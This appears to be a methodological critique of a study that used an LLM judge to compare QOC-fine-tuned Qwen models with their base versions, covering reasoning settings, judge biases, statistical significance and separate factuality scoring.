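| Uncertainty | An exact binomial test of each comparison | The tie rule and the number of answers per question | Intervals, and more questions for the 27B comparison |

Qwen publishes both a pretrained version of the 9B model, with "Base" in its name, and an instruction-trained version. The names in Jansen's tables don't include "Base", so the opponents were probably the instruction-trained models, which are harder to beat.

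The reasoning setting is a bigger concern. According to its model card, Qwen's 0.8B model answers without reasoning unless the user turns reasoning on. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights*, a hosting company's copy of the 2B model's card, gives the same default for that model. Qwen's 4B model reasons by default. The 0.8B model scores 29.7% on MMLU-Pro without reasoning and 42.3% with it. If Jansen used the defaults, the two smallest fine-tunes reasoned before answering and their opponents did not, which could explain part of their high win rates.

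Switching reasoning on may not have made the comparison fair either. Qwen warns that the 0.8B model is prone to reasoning loops that can stop it from finishing its answer, so the fine-tune could have won because it finished its answers. Either setting is defensible, but a reader needs to know which one Jansen used and how many answers were incomplete.

Even with identical settings, the win rate would not show that QOC itself helped. The four smaller models were trained on answers from a much larger one, and Gudibande and colleagues found that such imitation can impress judges without improving accuracy. The 27B model was trained only on its own output, and it gained the least. That fits the imitation explanation, but also Jansen's view that stronger base models leave less room for improvement. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could train another copy of each model on the 27B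 model's ordinary answers to the same tasks. If the QOC fine-tune beat that copy, the difference would be due to QOC.

A test of questions that suit QOC is reasonable for a decision-support tool, but it gives little evidence about other uses. Jansen acknowledges that synthetic tasks can't capture the complexity of real use. A script also generated the training tasks, and if the same script or similar templates produced the test questions, the fine-tuned models had the advantage of having trained on similar questions.

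**The judge** is one of the study's better choices. Gemini is not a Qwen model and did not write the training answers, which makes preference leakage less likely. But its knowledge is limited. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), the judge's model card, reports a score of 43.3% on SimpleQA Verified, well above the other small models listed. The background information supplied with each question should make up for some of this, if it was included in the judge's prompt and the judge checked the answers against it.

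**Order and length.** Katoch and colleagues estimated that, on MT-Bench, answer order and an extra standard deviation of length each shifted a 50% win rate by about 4 percentage points. If both effects had favoured the fine-tunes to that extent, removing them would reduce the 27B fine-tune's 61 wins to about 53, but the smallest fine-tune's 98 wins only to about 97.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could have stronger biases than that. Soumik found that two older Gemini models strongly preferred answers in Markdown, and an answer that compares options by criteria is easy to format with headings and tables. Position probably didn't decide most of the votes, because the fine-tunes' wins ranged from 12 to 98. If Jansen used the same order throughout, a judge that mostly chose by position would probably have given the fine-tunes similar numbers of wins. Length is harder to rule out because it may have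 varied from model to model. If the fine-tunes' answers were nearly always longer, there would also be too few comparisons with shorter ones to correct for length statistically, which is the positivity problem.

**Correctness.** Many decision questions have no single right answer, since two sensible people can weigh running costs and range differently and buy different vans. Jansen describes the comparison as a measure of "practical answer quality" and doesn't claim that the fine-tunes are more truthful, so faulting the paper for not proving that would be unfair.

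An evaluator can still check some parts of these answers. The test can include questions that have only one right answer given the background information, for example because only one van fits the budget. For the other questions, someone who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can check whether it states the prices and distances correctly and whether its reasons support its recommendation. Jansen hopes that QOC will lead to "more reliable" decision support, and these checks would test that more directly than a preference vote.

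Without an answer key, a reader can still work out what the win rate would imply if the judge had considered only correctness. If that judge made no mistakes, a 98% win rate would require the fine-tuned model to be right on at least 96 of 100 questions and the base model to be right on at most 4. That is hard to believe of a 0.8B model that loses to a larger one 88 times out of 100. Clarity, completeness or some other quality almost certainly contributed to the 98% win rate.

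The four smaller fine-tunes beat their base models by margins far too large to be chance. The evidence for the 27B model is weaker. Its 61 wins give p ≈ 0.035 and a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 71% for the win rate. With one fewer win, p would have been about 0.057. Jansen tested 15 pairings and reports no correction for multiple comparisons, so this borderline result deserves some caution.

Jansen also combines all the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, where the 95% intervals of the tuned and untuned 27B models overlap almost entirely (4.9 to 7.9 and 4.5 to 7.4). This overlap doesn't contradict the direct comparison, because the scores are all relative to the untuned 0.8B model, which took part in only one pairing and won only 2 of its 100 contests. The uncertainty in that result widens every other interval.

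The binomial test treats an even split of the votes as "equal performance", but that means equal preference, not equal accuracy.

### Asking a judge about factual accuracy

An evaluator can ask the judge to rate factual accuracy separately instead of asking for one overall preference. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, EACL student workshop, 2026) scores several ways of fine-tuning LLaMA-7B separately on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering constructive guidance when refusing a harmful request).

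Llama 3.1 70B rated factuality on general instructions by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The score is the share of answers it judged at least as good as the reference, so a tie counts as a success. The judge scored conciseness the same way. The table gives some of the results on AlpacaEval's instructions at temperature 1. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in classic RLHF, and KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

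| Model | Factuality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 60.5% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 56.1% |
| DPO | 66.2% | 25.6% |
| KTO | 66.9% | 31.9% |

LLaMA-7B dates from 2023, so the method is more interesting than the scores. A single win rate would have hidden that PPO made answers more concise without improving factuality, while DPO improved factuality without making answers more concise. Janiak and colleagues warn that win rates in earlier work may have reflected style or conciseness as well as accuracy.

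Janiak and colleagues also checked the judge against people, which Jansen did not. Three expert annotators applied the same criteria to 1,920 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on factuality 77.6% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the people and the judge would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted 75% of the answers at random. The answers came from four models other than the fine-tunes under study, including the judge itself, so agreement on the fine-tunes' answers could be higher or lower. When Janiak and colleagues compared different language-model judges on some of the fine-tunes, the judges agreed on factuality between 60.6% and 84.1% of the time.

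A factuality score of this kind is still a judge's opinion, though on a narrower question. Under the instructions, an answer is inferior if it fails to give the correct answer or contains factual errors, but the judge's only answer key is the reference, which may be wrong. Janiak and colleagues count completeness as part of factuality, so a longer answer can score higher by covering more. DPO and KTO had the highest factuality scores in the table and the least concise answers. Their answers may have been more accurate, but the judge may also have rewarded them for covering more. Checking individual claims would help distinguish these explanations.

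The judge's prompt also has faults. It always puts the reference before the model's answer, and counting ties as successes does not remove any position bias this causes. In one of its worked examples, the question is whether the word "dish" is related to "grass". The answer rated as factually better includes the claim that "dish" was a Proto-Slavic word for grass. That is false of the English word, which comes from the Latin *discus*. The researchers probably translated the example from Polish, in which the words for dish, grass and digestion (*potrawa*, *trawa*, *trawienie*) are related. If the judge was given the English version, its instructions on factuality included an example that rewarded a false statement. Readers can find a fault like this only if the researchers publish the prompt, as Janiak and colleagues did.

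### Matching the claim to the evidence

Jansen's results support the claim that this judge preferred the fine-tunes on these questions. The support is strong for the smaller models and tentative for the 27B model, and in both cases it depends on the missing details about order and settings. Any stronger claim would need other evidence.

| Claim about the fine-tune | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
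| "Preferred" | A direct comparison with a named base model under stated settings, answers in random or swapped order, a stated judge and tie rule, and an interval above 50% |
| "Preferred at equal length" | All of the above, plus the length distributions and either enough pairs of similar length or new answers written to the same length, with the interval for those pairs or the adjusted estimate still above 50% |
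| "More accurate on these questions" | Both models' answers to the same questions, scored against a key or by a blind fact-check, with a gain that a paired test such as McNemar's can distinguish from chance |
| "More truthful in general" | Accuracy gains on several independent sets of questions, covering different subjects, long answers and false premises, with wrong and declined answers counted separately |
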